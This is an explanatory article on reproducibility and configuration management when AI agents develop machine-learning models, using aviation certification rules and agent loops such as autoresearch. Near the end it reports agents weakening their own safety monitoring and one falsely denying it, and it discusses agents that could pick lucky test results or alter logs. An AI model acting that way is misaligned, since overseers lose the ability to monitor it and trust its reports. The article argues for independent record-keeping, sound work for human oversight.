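# Reproducibility and configuration management when AI agents develop machine-learning models

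## Training runs, development agents and the meanings of "reproducible"

A machine-learning result is reproducible if someone can repeat the work behind it and get the same result. Configuration management is the engineering discipline of identifying every artefact that goes into a product, giving each one a version, and changing it only under a defined procedure. Aircraft makers have practised it for decades, and developers who want to put a trained model into a safety-critical system now face similar requirements. Those requirements are harder to meet for a trained model than for ordinary software, partly because "the same result" can mean anything from identical numbers inside the model to a similar score on a test. AI systems also do a growing share of the development work. They may rewrite the training code many times a day, and would probably write different code if they started over.

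### From recipe to trained model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a hypothetical network takes the pixels of an image from a camera on an approaching aircraft and outputs the position of a runway, or a signal that there is none.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training code takes a small batch of labelled pictures, measures how wrong the network's answers are, works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves all of them slightly:

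wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ, Bₜ)

Here wₜ is the set of all the weights at step t, Bₜ is the batch of pictures, L is the loss (the measure of error), ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Most real training code uses a more elaborate update that also uses earlier gradients, but the structure is the same. After many thousands of steps the code stops, and the final weights are the trained model. During training the code saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimiser's internal state, so that a crash does not lose the whole run.

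A training run is one execution of this code, from initial weights to trained model. The recipe is everything that the developers declare as input to the run: data, code, settings such as the learning rate, random seed, software versions and hardware. The seed is a number that starts the pseudo-random generator, and the same seed always yields the same sequence of "random" numbers. It therefore fixes the initial weights, the order of the pictures and any random cropping or darkening of them. If a software library updates itself overnight and nobody writes down the new version, the update influences the run but is not part of the recipe, because nobody declared it.

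After training, the developers test the runway network on pictures that they kept out of training, and it misses 2.0% of runways. When they retrain it with other seeds, the miss rate varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, so about two in three retrained networks have a miss rate between 1.9% and 2.1%. Seed variance is this spread between runs that differ only in seed or in uncontrolled hardware effects.

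### What a development agent does

A development agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs a training pipeline over many steps with little human direction. The pipeline is all the code that prepares the data, trains the network and scores it. The agent is built around a large language model, and a program called the harness connects that model to a computer. This connection can be quite simple. Faraday, a research agent that Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) present in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, has five tools: patching a file, reading a file, listing a directory, searching through files and running shell commands. The harness appends every action and its output to a history, and the model chooses its next action based on that history.

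In one turn of the loop for the runway network, the agent might read the results of the last run and find that most of the missed runways are in pictures taken at dusk. It then edits the data code to darken a fraction of the training pictures, trains the network with the edited recipe, and compares the new miss rate with the old one. If the rate has fallen, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the earlier code. In the hypothetical case, the agent makes 200 edits in a week, or one every 50 minutes if it works day and night.

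The development path is the sequence of edits, trial runs and decisions. The final recipe contains only the edits the agent kept, so an engineer cannot tell from it how many alternatives the agent tried or why it dropped them. The number of attempts affects how much weight a good score deserves, because the best of many will look better than it is. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), lists picking a result from many attempts after the fact as one reason an agent's claim may not hold up.

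Automated search for better models is older than language models. Ding and colleagues point to programs such as Auto-WEKA, which searched a constrained space for the best combination of learning algorithm and settings, using a success criterion that a computer could check. An engineer can write down such a space in advance and run the search again. By default, a development agent isn't confined to such a space and can change any line it has permission to edit, which may include the code that computes the score. Like the older programs, the runway agent has a definite number to improve. Falck and colleagues note that harnesses such as autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, depend on having such a number, and that many research tasks have none.

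### How much of the work agents do

The best figures come from companies that build general-purpose language models. Anthropic's model Claude writes 90% of the company's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Infobae, citing Anthropic's securities filing, reported in October 2026 that Claude's share of code contributions was over 90% in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

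An agent that writes code under instruction does less than one that runs the development, and Anthropic reports the two separately. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. About 90% of the work is "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. The share that Claude leads rose from next to nothing in February to a quarter in August, when about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company. Anthropic measured these figures itself. If they are roughly right, the 26% corresponds to development agents in the sense used here, while the 90% mostly describes engineers with a very productive assistant.

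Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were automated with humans still involved. But by the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to design, train and debug its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

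The nonprofit evaluator METR provided an outside check on Anthropic, spending 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't rework the estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

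None of these companies certifies aircraft equipment, and an avionics supplier may delegate much less to its agents, but Anthropic's experience with its coding tool, Claude Code, is still directly relevant to configuration management. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the team behind the tool, nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, and that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An auditor who finds a gap in a conventional project's records can usually ask the engineer who made the change. If an agent wrote the code, there may be nobody to ask, so the records have to be complete.

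### Where chance enters

Chance affects both the agent and the training run, so repeating the process may produce a different recipe, and even the same recipe may produce different weights.

The agent's choices vary because a language model normally draws each piece of text from a probability distribution. Two agents with the same instructions and pipeline may try different edits first, and their later decisions build on those edits. The provider may also have replaced the model since the first attempt.

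Fixing the seed removes the randomness that developers introduce on purpose, but the weights can still vary between runs. A GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic, may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit can grow.

A little algebra shows how the two kinds of chance combine. Let M be the miss rate of the network that comes out of a whole week of agent work, and let q be the final recipe with its seed left open. Then

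Var(M) = E[Var(M | q)] + Var(E[M | q])

The first term on the right is the average seed variance within a recipe. The second is the variance between the recipes the agent might have written. For the runway network, the seed standard deviation is 0.10 points. If the agent repeated its week of work many times, and the average miss rates of the resulting recipes had a standard deviation of 0.30 points (an invented number), the total standard deviation would be √(0.10² + 0.30²), or about 0.32 points. Perfectly deterministic hardware would let anyone rebuild each week's network exactly from its recipe, but it would not reduce the spread between weeks.

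The two also interact, because the agent decides which edits to keep by comparing noisy scores. The difference in miss rate between single runs of two equally good recipes has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.10, or about 0.14 points. An edit that does nothing will therefore appear to improve the miss rate by 0.14 points or more about one time in six. If all 200 edits were useless and the agent judged each on a fresh pair of runs, about 32 would appear to help by at least that much. The recipe can thus end up containing edits that the agent kept because of seed variance.

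### Five notions of reproducibility

People who call a trained model reproducible may mean any of the following. The last column gives the nearest term used by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing.

| Notion | What stays fixed | What has to match | Nearest ACM term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights (bitwise reproduction) | The whole recipe, including seed and hardware | Every bit of every weight | Repeatability or reproducibility |
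| Statistically equivalent models (statistical reproduction) | The recipe, apart from seed and uncontrolled hardware effects | Measured behaviour, within a stated tolerance | Repeatability or reproducibility |
| A run verified from its records | The logs and checkpoints of the original run | The records and whatever part of the run a checker recomputes | None |
| The same conclusion from independently written code | The question and a description of the method | The conclusion | Replicability |
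| A repeated development path | The task, the starting pipeline and the agent | The edits, or at least the quality of the final recipe | None |

Testing the runway network for identical weights means comparing two files, and a single differing bit fails the test. Testing for statistical equivalence requires a tolerance agreed in advance. A retrained network that misses 2.1% passes if the developers have agreed on 0.2 points either way, but fails if they have agreed on 0.05. Verification from records doesn't require a second full run. The checker relies on a provenance record, which logs the inputs, tools and actors that produced an artefact, and may recompute a stretch between two checkpoints. The development path can be tested by a replay, which re-executes the agent's recorded actions with no new decisions, or by a fresh attempt, in which the agent makes its decisions again. Even if a replay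 succeeds perfectly, a fresh attempt by the same agent may take a different path.

Falck and colleagues give an example of reaching a conclusion from independently written code. Their agent receives a published paper with one results figure blacked out, an hour, and a seventh of a GPU, and has to write and run its own version of the experiment, scaled down where necessary. Another AI system then grades the attempt, partly on whether the experiment tests the paper's claim and whether the evidence supports it, so a matching plot is not enough. Falck and colleagues stress that a paper always leaves out details, which whoever replicates it has to fill in. This makes the approach less suitable for rebuilding a particular model but useful for learning whether a finding depends on one team's code.

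The ACM's current *Artifact Review and Badging* policy, from 2020, defines its terms by who does the work and with what set-up. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result with the same set-up, reproducibility that a different team does so with the same set-up, and replicability that a different team does so with its own set-up. (The ACM previously used the last two words the other way round, and older papers still do.) The table has double entries because rerunning the runway recipe is repeatability when the developer does it and reproducibility when a certification authority does. The policy has no term for checking a run without repeating it. It also has no term for repeating the process that led to the experiment, which was hardly practical when people did the development.

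*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2021) classifies reproducibility differently. One scale describes what the original team shares, which may be a description alone, a description with code, a description with data, or all three. Another describes how much of the repeated experiment must match the original. The strictest degree requires the same outcome. The middle degree allows a different outcome if the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and the loosest allows the analysis to differ too, as long as the conclusion is the same. Identical weights meet the strictest degree, and statistically equivalent models generally meet the middle one.

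Researchers release their code more often than the other materials needed for a rerun. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces that a rerun needs. The sample is small and covers published research, which did not have to satisfy a regulator. Still, the missing items are the ones that a development agent produces in bulk and that a recipe alone does not preserve.

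### A model that trains only once

The runway network is small enough for its developers to train it ten or twenty times, so they know that its seed standard deviation is 0.10 points. But pretraining a frontier language model, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, may occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months, and the developers normally do it once. One run gives no estimate of seed variance, so developers can't tell from it how much a second model from the same recipe would differ. They can measure the variance on smaller models and extrapolate, but the large model may behave differently.

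The development path and the training run are also harder to separate at this scale. If the loss jumps during pretraining, engineers (or an agent) may go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some data and continue. The recipe is then incomplete until the run has finished, and repeating the run means repeating the interventions too. A full repetition would cost about as much as the original, so an outside checker has to work mostly from the run's records.

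## What aviation and safety-case standards require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, set out detailed objectives for machine learning in the second issue of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as early guidance that precedes formal rules. The agency can still apply the objectives to individual projects through special conditions, and has done so for several manufacturers, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

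The central concept is learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and handles new inputs. Conventional software development follows a V-shaped process that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In a first joint report in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a developer of vision systems for aircraft, extended the V to a W by adding data management, training and verification of the trained model. Their second report, *CoDANN II* (2021), reproduces the W diagram.

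Each objective in the Concept Paper states what the applicant (the company seeking approval) should do. Many objectives also come with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes how EASA expects applicants to satisfy them. An objective and its means of compliance sometimes set different expectations, as they do for reproducibility.

Aviation also grades components by the worst effect their failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). For now, EASA accepts machine learning only in aircraft components at level C or below. The hypothetical runway network could therefore cross-check other landing aids if its failure would be no worse than major, but it could not be the only guidance for a landing in fog.

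### The passages that bear on reproduction

In EASA's numbering, DM stands for data management, LM for learning management, CM for configuration management and SL for supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples.

| Passage | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DM-07-4 (a means of compliance) | Trace every data set back to its source data, and show that each operation on the data is reproducible |
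| LM-02 | Set requirements for training, including the hardware and software, the strategy for choosing initial weights, and the settings |
| LM-03 | Document what credit it seeks from the training environment, and qualify the environment accordingly |
| LM-05 | Document the result of training |
| LM-07-SL | Account for bias and variance in choosing a family of models, and give evidence that the training process is reproducible |
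| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm |
| CM-01 | Apply configuration management to the component's life-cycle data |

None of these passages asks for identical weights. They don't share one definition of reproducibility either.

EASA's CM-01 lists reproducibility as a configuration management principle, along with versioning, baselining (approving and freezing a set of items as a reference for later changes), change control (proposing, assessing, approving and recording changes), problem reporting and archiving. EASA does not define reproducibility there. Given the other principles on the list, it most naturally means that developers can restore a baseline and repeat what they did with it, but EASA does not specify how closely the second result must match the first.

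DM-07-4 is stricter, though it concerns data and not weights. Most data operations are deterministic, so a developer can rerun them on the source files and check that the output is bit-for-bit identical. Hand labelling and random operations are exceptions. Two people may draw the edge of a runway differently. The runway agent chose at random which training pictures to darken to imitate dusk, so the developers need either the seed or a stored copy of the darkened set to reproduce that operation.

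The wording of LM-07-SL sounds like a demand to train the network again. But the means of compliance concerns the variance of the model family, a statistical quantity. Suppose the network reports the horizontal position of the runway threshold in an image. Let f(x; D) be its answer for image x after training on data set D, and let y be the true position. If the developers could draw many data sets of the same size from the same source, the average squared error would be

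E[(f(x; D) − y)²] = (E[f(x; D)] − y)² + Var(f(x; D))

where the averages run over the data sets. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the networks are off by 3 pixels on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, which corresponds to a typical error of 5 pixels. EASA's advice is to choose a family flexible enough to keep the bias low, but not so flexible that the variance becomes high, "in order to ensure reproducibility".

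This property is independent of bitwise reproduction. A deterministic computer would produce the same weights every time from the same data, but the 4-pixel scatter would remain because it comes from which pictures happened to be in the training set. Conversely, every weight could differ between two runs of a low-variance family while the reported positions stayed within a fraction of a pixel. EASA's suggested methods for estimating variance, such as holding out parts of the data in turn or resampling it at random, all vary the data, so they pick up seed variance only if each refit also uses a new seed.

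A developer who showed only that a rerun gives identical weights could claim to have met the objective as worded, since identical weights are evidence of a reproducible training process, but would not have followed EASA's means of compliance. A developer who measured only the variance would have followed them without repeating the original run. Because the means of compliance are "anticipated" and not binding, either developer would do well to agree on the evidence with EASA in advance.

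EASA uses "variance" differently in the nearby objective LM-08, which concerns the model that the developers finally select. There it means the variance of that model's error on its development data. Under a literal reading, a developer can compute this from a single trained network, in which case it doesn't show how a second network would differ.

LM-11 is closer to what most engineers would call repeatability. The applicant analyses how disturbances such as replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors affect the result of training. EASA also lists random initialisation, optimisation methods and the tuning of settings as possible sources of instability, and writes that managing these effects helps to demonstrate "learning process repeatability". Random initialisation is a main cause of seed variance, so the measured spread among the retrained runway networks would be evidence for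 LM-11. EASA leaves the applicant to decide how many runs are enough and which statistical test to apply to them.

The mention of tuning matters for development agents because an agent's search through settings is part of how the network was produced. Of these objectives, LM-11 comes closest to covering the development path, but it does so only through an example.

### What the developers have to keep

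The means of compliance for CM-01 lists what the applicant should manage as configuration items: the collected data, the training, validation and test data sets behind the frozen model, and all the tooling that transformed the data. It does not list the training code, the settings, the seed, the versions of the training software, the hardware or the trained weights.

EASA still appears to consider these important. CM-01 covers the component's life-cycle data, a broad term, and LM-02 requires the applicant to identify the training hardware, software and settings. For reused models, EASA asks for particular attention to the versioning of the model itself, so it evidently expects the weights to be controlled. By inference, the training code needs control too, because nobody could restore a baseline of the training process without it.

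LM-02 less clearly requires the seed. It calls for an initialisation *strategy*, and a developer could meet that requirement by stating that the initial weights come from a normal distribution with a certain spread. That is enough information to start a similar run, but not to repeat the original exactly.

Leaving parts of the full recipe off the list of named items is harmless if an experienced team tracks them out of habit. It is riskier if an agent follows the list literally. If the runway agent changes the learning rate in the training script, none of the items that EASA names changes, so a system that tracks only those items will not detect the change.

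LM-05 has a similar gap. EASA expects the records to include the training curves, which show loss and error falling during the run, and the performance on the validation data. The Concept Paper acknowledges that developers train repeatedly, with different settings or even different types of model, until the performance is good enough. It does not specify whether they should keep records of the attempts they abandon. For the runway network, those attempts could be most of the 200 edits.

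Changing the training recipe takes more work after a model is approved. EASA gives the example of a developer who updates an approved model with a newer version of the training framework, the software library that does the training. The data objectives largely remain met, but the learning objectives apply again, from the description of the architecture to the stability and robustness analyses. An agent may update a library in seconds to get rid of a warning message. If it does so after approval, the developer could have to revisit a large part of the certification file, rather than just retrain the model once or twice.

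### How far training resembles compiling

The practice of checking whether an artefact can be rebuilt comes from conventional software. DO-178C, the avionics software standard accepted by EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), provides for a conformity review before release. Among other things, the reviewers check that they can regenerate the executable from the archived source code. The company therefore archives the build instructions and a list of the compiler, linker and other tools, with their versions. In practice, engineers rebuild the program with those tools and compare it with the released one. If the files differ, they look for a harmless cause, such as an embedded time stamp.

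Regenerating the program from its source code shows that the program in the aircraft was built from the code the engineers reviewed. It also lets the company repair a fault many years later without accidentally changing anything else.

Training a model is partly like compiling a program, with the recipe as source code and the weights as the executable. In both cases a machine produces something that no engineer wrote by hand, and the result depends on the versions of the tools. A bitwise reproduction of the runway network would be strong evidence that the declared recipe produced those weights and that no undeclared data influenced them.

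In their joint work, EASA and Daedalean rejected a full analogy between training and compilation. They point out that, unlike in compilation, "the whole training process influences the output", from the data to the specialised hardware (quoted in Aviation Today's *Second EASA Joint Report Explains Key Elements*, 2021).

The deeper difference is that source code specifies a program's behaviour, while a training recipe specifies only the procedure for producing a network. Two correct compilers may turn the same well-formed program into different executables, but both will do what the language specifies, so an engineer can learn what the executable does by reading the source. Two training runs may follow the same recipe correctly, differ only in rounding, and produce networks that fail to detect different runways, and an engineer can't work out which ones by reading the recipe.

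A programmer who corrects one line of code can usually work out which functions the change affects. But if the developers add 500 pictures taken at dusk and retrain the network, every weight may change, and the network may perform slightly worse on pictures taken at noon. They would have to test the whole network again even if they could reproduce the old one perfectly.

The DO-178C requirement still applies to part of the process. Once the weights are final, EASA's objective IMP-05 requires normal development assurance, and for airborne software the Concept Paper refers to the existing guidance, which recognises DO-178C. The frozen weights are then in effect part of the source. The supplier converts them to a format suited to the flight computer, combines them with the code that runs the network and builds an executable, all with tools that can be made deterministic. It is therefore reasonable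 to require exact regeneration of the executable from the weights. The process that produces the weights from data has to meet only the looser expectations of LM-07-SL and LM-11. The supplier must never lose the weights file, because it may have no way of recreating it.

### Credit from the training environment

Avionics companies seldom have to qualify a compiler, which means showing the authority that the tool is dependable, because their tests of the executable would normally reveal the compiler's mistakes. They must qualify a tool when they rely on it to skip or reduce some other check and don't verify its output.

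LM-03 applies this reasoning to training. "Credit" means that the authority accepts the use of the environment as evidence for something the applicant would otherwise have to show. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants should qualify the training environment if they want to claim that the training process reliably produces a safe model, but preferably they should rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, gives a similar rule for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a degree that matches the risk. This rule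 is also relevant to development agents, whose edits may or may not get an independent check.

If the supplier of the runway network trains one network, freezes it and verifies it in full, the supplier relies little on the training environment. If it instead tests ten networks from the same recipe, finds them all satisfactory and proposes to install an eleventh after a shortened test, it is relying on the environment to make the eleventh like the others. It would then have to qualify the processors, drivers and software libraries used in training. Evidence of reproducibility could support such a proposal, but few suppliers are likely to find the shorter test worth the effort.

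### Safety cases: AMLAS and AMLAS-RL

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), a method for writing a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method is not specific to aviation, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the aviation standards committee considered it when drafting its own document.

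AMLAS divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers produce artefacts and use them to complete a template for part of the safety argument. In the model learning stage, they train candidate models and test them on internal data, repeating this until they have one that is good enough. They keep a model development log of their choices, such as the type of model and its settings, and the reasons for them. Verification uses separate data that the developers should not have seen.

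In the AMLAS argument about learning, the developers argue that the chosen model meets its safety requirements on the internal test data and that they developed it appropriately, including their choice of model type and parameters. Neither claim depends on a second training run. EASA asks for evidence that training is reproducible, while AMLAS calls for sensible decisions that the developers can explain.

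A development agent can write such a log effortlessly, which is a reason to read it carefully. Seed variance can make useless edits appear to help, and the agent could give a plausible engineering reason for each one. To argue that a choice was appropriate, the developers need to know that its effect was larger than the seed variance, which requires repeated runs for the important choices. So although AMLAS doesn't require reproduction, a convincing argument about an agent's choices may depend on it.

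The original method covers supervised learning. AMLAS-RL (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards instead of labelled examples. It arranges the stages as an iterative process. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything.

Reinforcement learning makes reproduction harder because the vehicle learns from what happens when it moves. A small difference early in training changes where it goes and therefore what data it collects, whereas the runway network learns from a fixed set of pictures that developers can freeze and archive. The simulator and the reward rule serve much of the purpose that the data set serves in supervised learning, so developers would have to control them just as strictly.

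### Where the rules stand in December 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. As a first step, it published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment (a draft rule), for comment on 10 November 2025. The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and EASA intends the framework to be extendable to more areas of aviation. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 2 of the Concept Paper as the basis for the work, so the objectives above will probably influence the final rules.

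AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, which would apply the framework to the individual domains of aviation, was due in 2026. It had not appeared by 28 April 2026, the date of the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, prepared for a conference in September, lists the first proposal among recent work but not the second, so the second was probably still outstanding in the autumn.

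EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and more highly automated systems (EASA, 2026). Issue 2 remains the version to work from until Issue 3 is final.

EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are jointly developing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that would give applicants a common way to satisfy European and US authorities. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft. The standard's first issue covers only supervised-learning models that do not change once in service. For aircraft, it covers systems up to level C, the same limit EASA sets. For air traffic systems, which have separate scales, its limit is one level higher than the Concept Paper's.

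The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June, but it is unclear whether it kept to that schedule. The September headlines on the EUROCAE page that carries Taylor (2026), *NEWSblog September 2026*, are about other documents, so they don't show whether the standard was published in the summer or delayed. A delay would matter to EASA, because Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its main concern about the standard was whether it would be ready in time to support the new rules.

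### The FAA's objection

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed model. They work for two helicopter manufacturers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, so this is industry's description of the FAA's view, but one of them comes from a company that has taken a neural network through the FAA's process.

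The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for several measurable characteristics of the trained model and to show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics include how closely the outputs match the expected ones, the expected error in use, the statistical confidence in an output, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The applicant also has to show that its data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

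There is a good case for this view, because the aircraft carries one particular set of weights and a meticulous process can still produce a bad network. If the supplier has tested those weights thoroughly, the authority learns nothing new about how they behave from knowing that the supplier could train the same network again. Under a strict version of the FAA's position, it would hardly matter that an agent had made 200 edits that it would not make again.

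In practice the FAA also looks at the development process. Collins Aerospace's network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a level D function that the company chose as a low-risk trial. The company submitted test results along with a description of the training data, the training procedure, the tools and the choice of parameters. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance for that network.

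Process evidence is useful partly because tests of a neural network are less informative than tests of ordinary software. Software engineers measure how much of a program's structure their tests have exercised, and treat unexercised code as a warning. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Process records also help engineers find the cause of a failure. If the runway network misplaces a runway in service, they can use the records to trace the model back to its data and training, and start looking there.

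Theory can't fill the gap yet. LM-04 asks for a bound on how much worse a model may perform in service than in development, and EASA gives a standard formula:

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the model family, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. With d of one million, n of ten million pictures and δ of 5%, the bound is about 55 percentage points, which is useless for a network that misses 2% of runways. EASA notes that the bounds for large networks are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

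Testing on fresh data gives better bounds only if the developers have used those data properly. Suppose the runway network must have a rate of badly misplaced runways below one in 100,000 pictures. If its true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the probability of seeing no such errors in n independent pictures would be (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 pictures. Finding no such errors in 300,000 pictures is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower.

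Now suppose the agent produced 200 candidate networks, each with an error rate of exactly one in 100,000, and tested them on the same 300,000 pictures. On average, ten would pass by luck. If the agent submits one of the ten, the authority receives a set of weights and a clean test result, just as it would from a supplier that had tested a single network once. The authority cannot tell the two cases apart by examining the deployed model.

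The Concept Paper warns that developers who change the model after a disappointing test may have invalidated their test data and may need a new, independent set. To apply that rule to an agent, an authority has to know how often the agent ran the test and what it changed afterwards, and only records of the development process can provide that information.

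## Configuration management when an agent makes the changes

Configuration management developed in projects where people made a few changes a week and could explain each one afterwards. Its main practices are identification, versioning, baselining, change control and problem reporting. All five are still useful when an agent makes the changes, but they rely on what engineers do without being told. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch harness is a good test case because its instructions are public and later systems have reused its loop.

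### Autoresearch and the record it leaves

Autoresearch lets an agent improve a small language model overnight without supervision. According to Garry's List, it consists of three files. The agent may not change prepare.py, which prepares the data and, according to the software vendor Verdent, also handles evaluation. The agent may change anything in train.py, which holds the model, the optimiser and the training loop in about 630 lines. The human writes the instructions in program.md, in plain English. Each run has a fixed time limit and is judged by one number (Fortune, 2026). That number is bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text (lower is better). Once the loop has started, the agent must not pause to ask whether to continue, because the human "might be asleep", according to the instructions quoted on Verdent's blog.

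*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) prints the instructions for a close variant. The agent edits train.py, commits the edit to Git (a version-control program), runs the training, reads the result and adds a row to results.tsv. It keeps the commit if the result improved and reverts the edit if the result got worse or the run crashed. Then it starts again.

A progress chart from the repository, reproduced by Garry's List, shows 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) reports about six minutes per run for an adapted version. At that pace, 83 experiments would take a little over eight hours.

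For each kept edit, Git stores the exact code, the version the agent started from, the time and the agent's message. The record of the other 68 edits depends on the command the agent uses to undo them. The command "git revert" adds a commit that cancels the edit, so both stay in the history. The command "git reset", which is more convenient in a loop like this, moves the branch back to the last good version and drops the edit from its history. By default, Git can still recover a dropped commit for 30 days on the machine where the agent worked, and may then delete it. Clones of the repository don't include it. After a month, the only trace of a discarded edit may be its row in results.tsv, which gives the score but not the code.

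The table isn't safe either. If Git tracks it, a hard reset can restore an older copy of the table along with the older code, which removes the new row. If Git doesn't track it, the row survives the reset, but the agent can later alter or delete any row without leaving a record.

Keeping a fuller record takes little effort. The loop in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) commits the training script and results of every attempt, including crashes, to a branch from which nothing is removed. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a set-up that saves the code before and after each edit, the prompt, the model's response and the decision to keep the edit or roll it back. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had their agent write down its motivation and the exact change before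 it submitted each job, and the result afterwards. The agent ran about a hundred experiments over ten weeks, and its own description in that log is the only record of the changes that were rejected.

In Wong's harness, a conventional program called the control plane keeps the records instead of the agent. It checks which files an edit touches, starts the training run, reads the score, decides whether to keep the edit and appends one record to a ledger. Before each trial, it writes a marker file. If the trial crashes, the marker remains, and no new trial can begin until the ledger has a record of the failed one. The ledger has a record of each of the 1,445 trials Wong ran on six tasks.

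For comparison, Wong also ran 50 trials with a loop that logged only valid runs, and 43 left no record. In one campaign all 30 trials failed, so the ledger was empty, just as if nobody had run any. An auditor who receives a log of successes therefore can't tell how many failures are missing. These figures don't estimate how much a typical agent loses, because the loop omitted failures by design and Wong chose the two tasks to have different failure rates.

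Records kept separately from the agent matter because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

Researchers disagree about how much to keep. Barba (2026) argues in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* that researchers should preserve code, tests and decision records, but that the transcript of a long session isn't worth keeping because so much of it may be dead ends. That is reasonable for a scientist who directs an agent and checks its drafts. But when an agent picks the best of 200 attempts, readers need to see the dead ends to judge how much a good score means. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system that keeps a time-ordered journal of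 every accepted request and the full text of every agent session. Text takes up little space compared with checkpoints, so a safety project has little reason to discard it.

### What each practice takes for granted

Identification means deciding which artefacts are configuration items. NASA's guidance includes tools and data among them, as well as source code. An engineer who creates a new file normally knows whether the project depends on it, and registers it if so. An agent may create dozens of files in a session, such as a script that filters out blurred pictures or a corrected list of labels, and a later run may depend on any of them. It is safer to keep everything in the workspace under configuration control unless someone has exempted it.

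Versioning is the easiest of the five to automate. DO-178C requires an unambiguous label for each configuration item and each successive version. People save a version when they think they have finished something, so they may leave out intermediate states. *Scientist World* (2026), a test environment for research agents, automatically commits the workspace after every turn, so the history is complete whether or not the agent considers a change worth saving. The reasons for changes are harder to capture. Barba suggests that the agent draft each commit message from the difference between the two versions, and that a researcher then correct it and take responsibility for it. Without the researcher's review, the message is a plausible but unchecked explanation.

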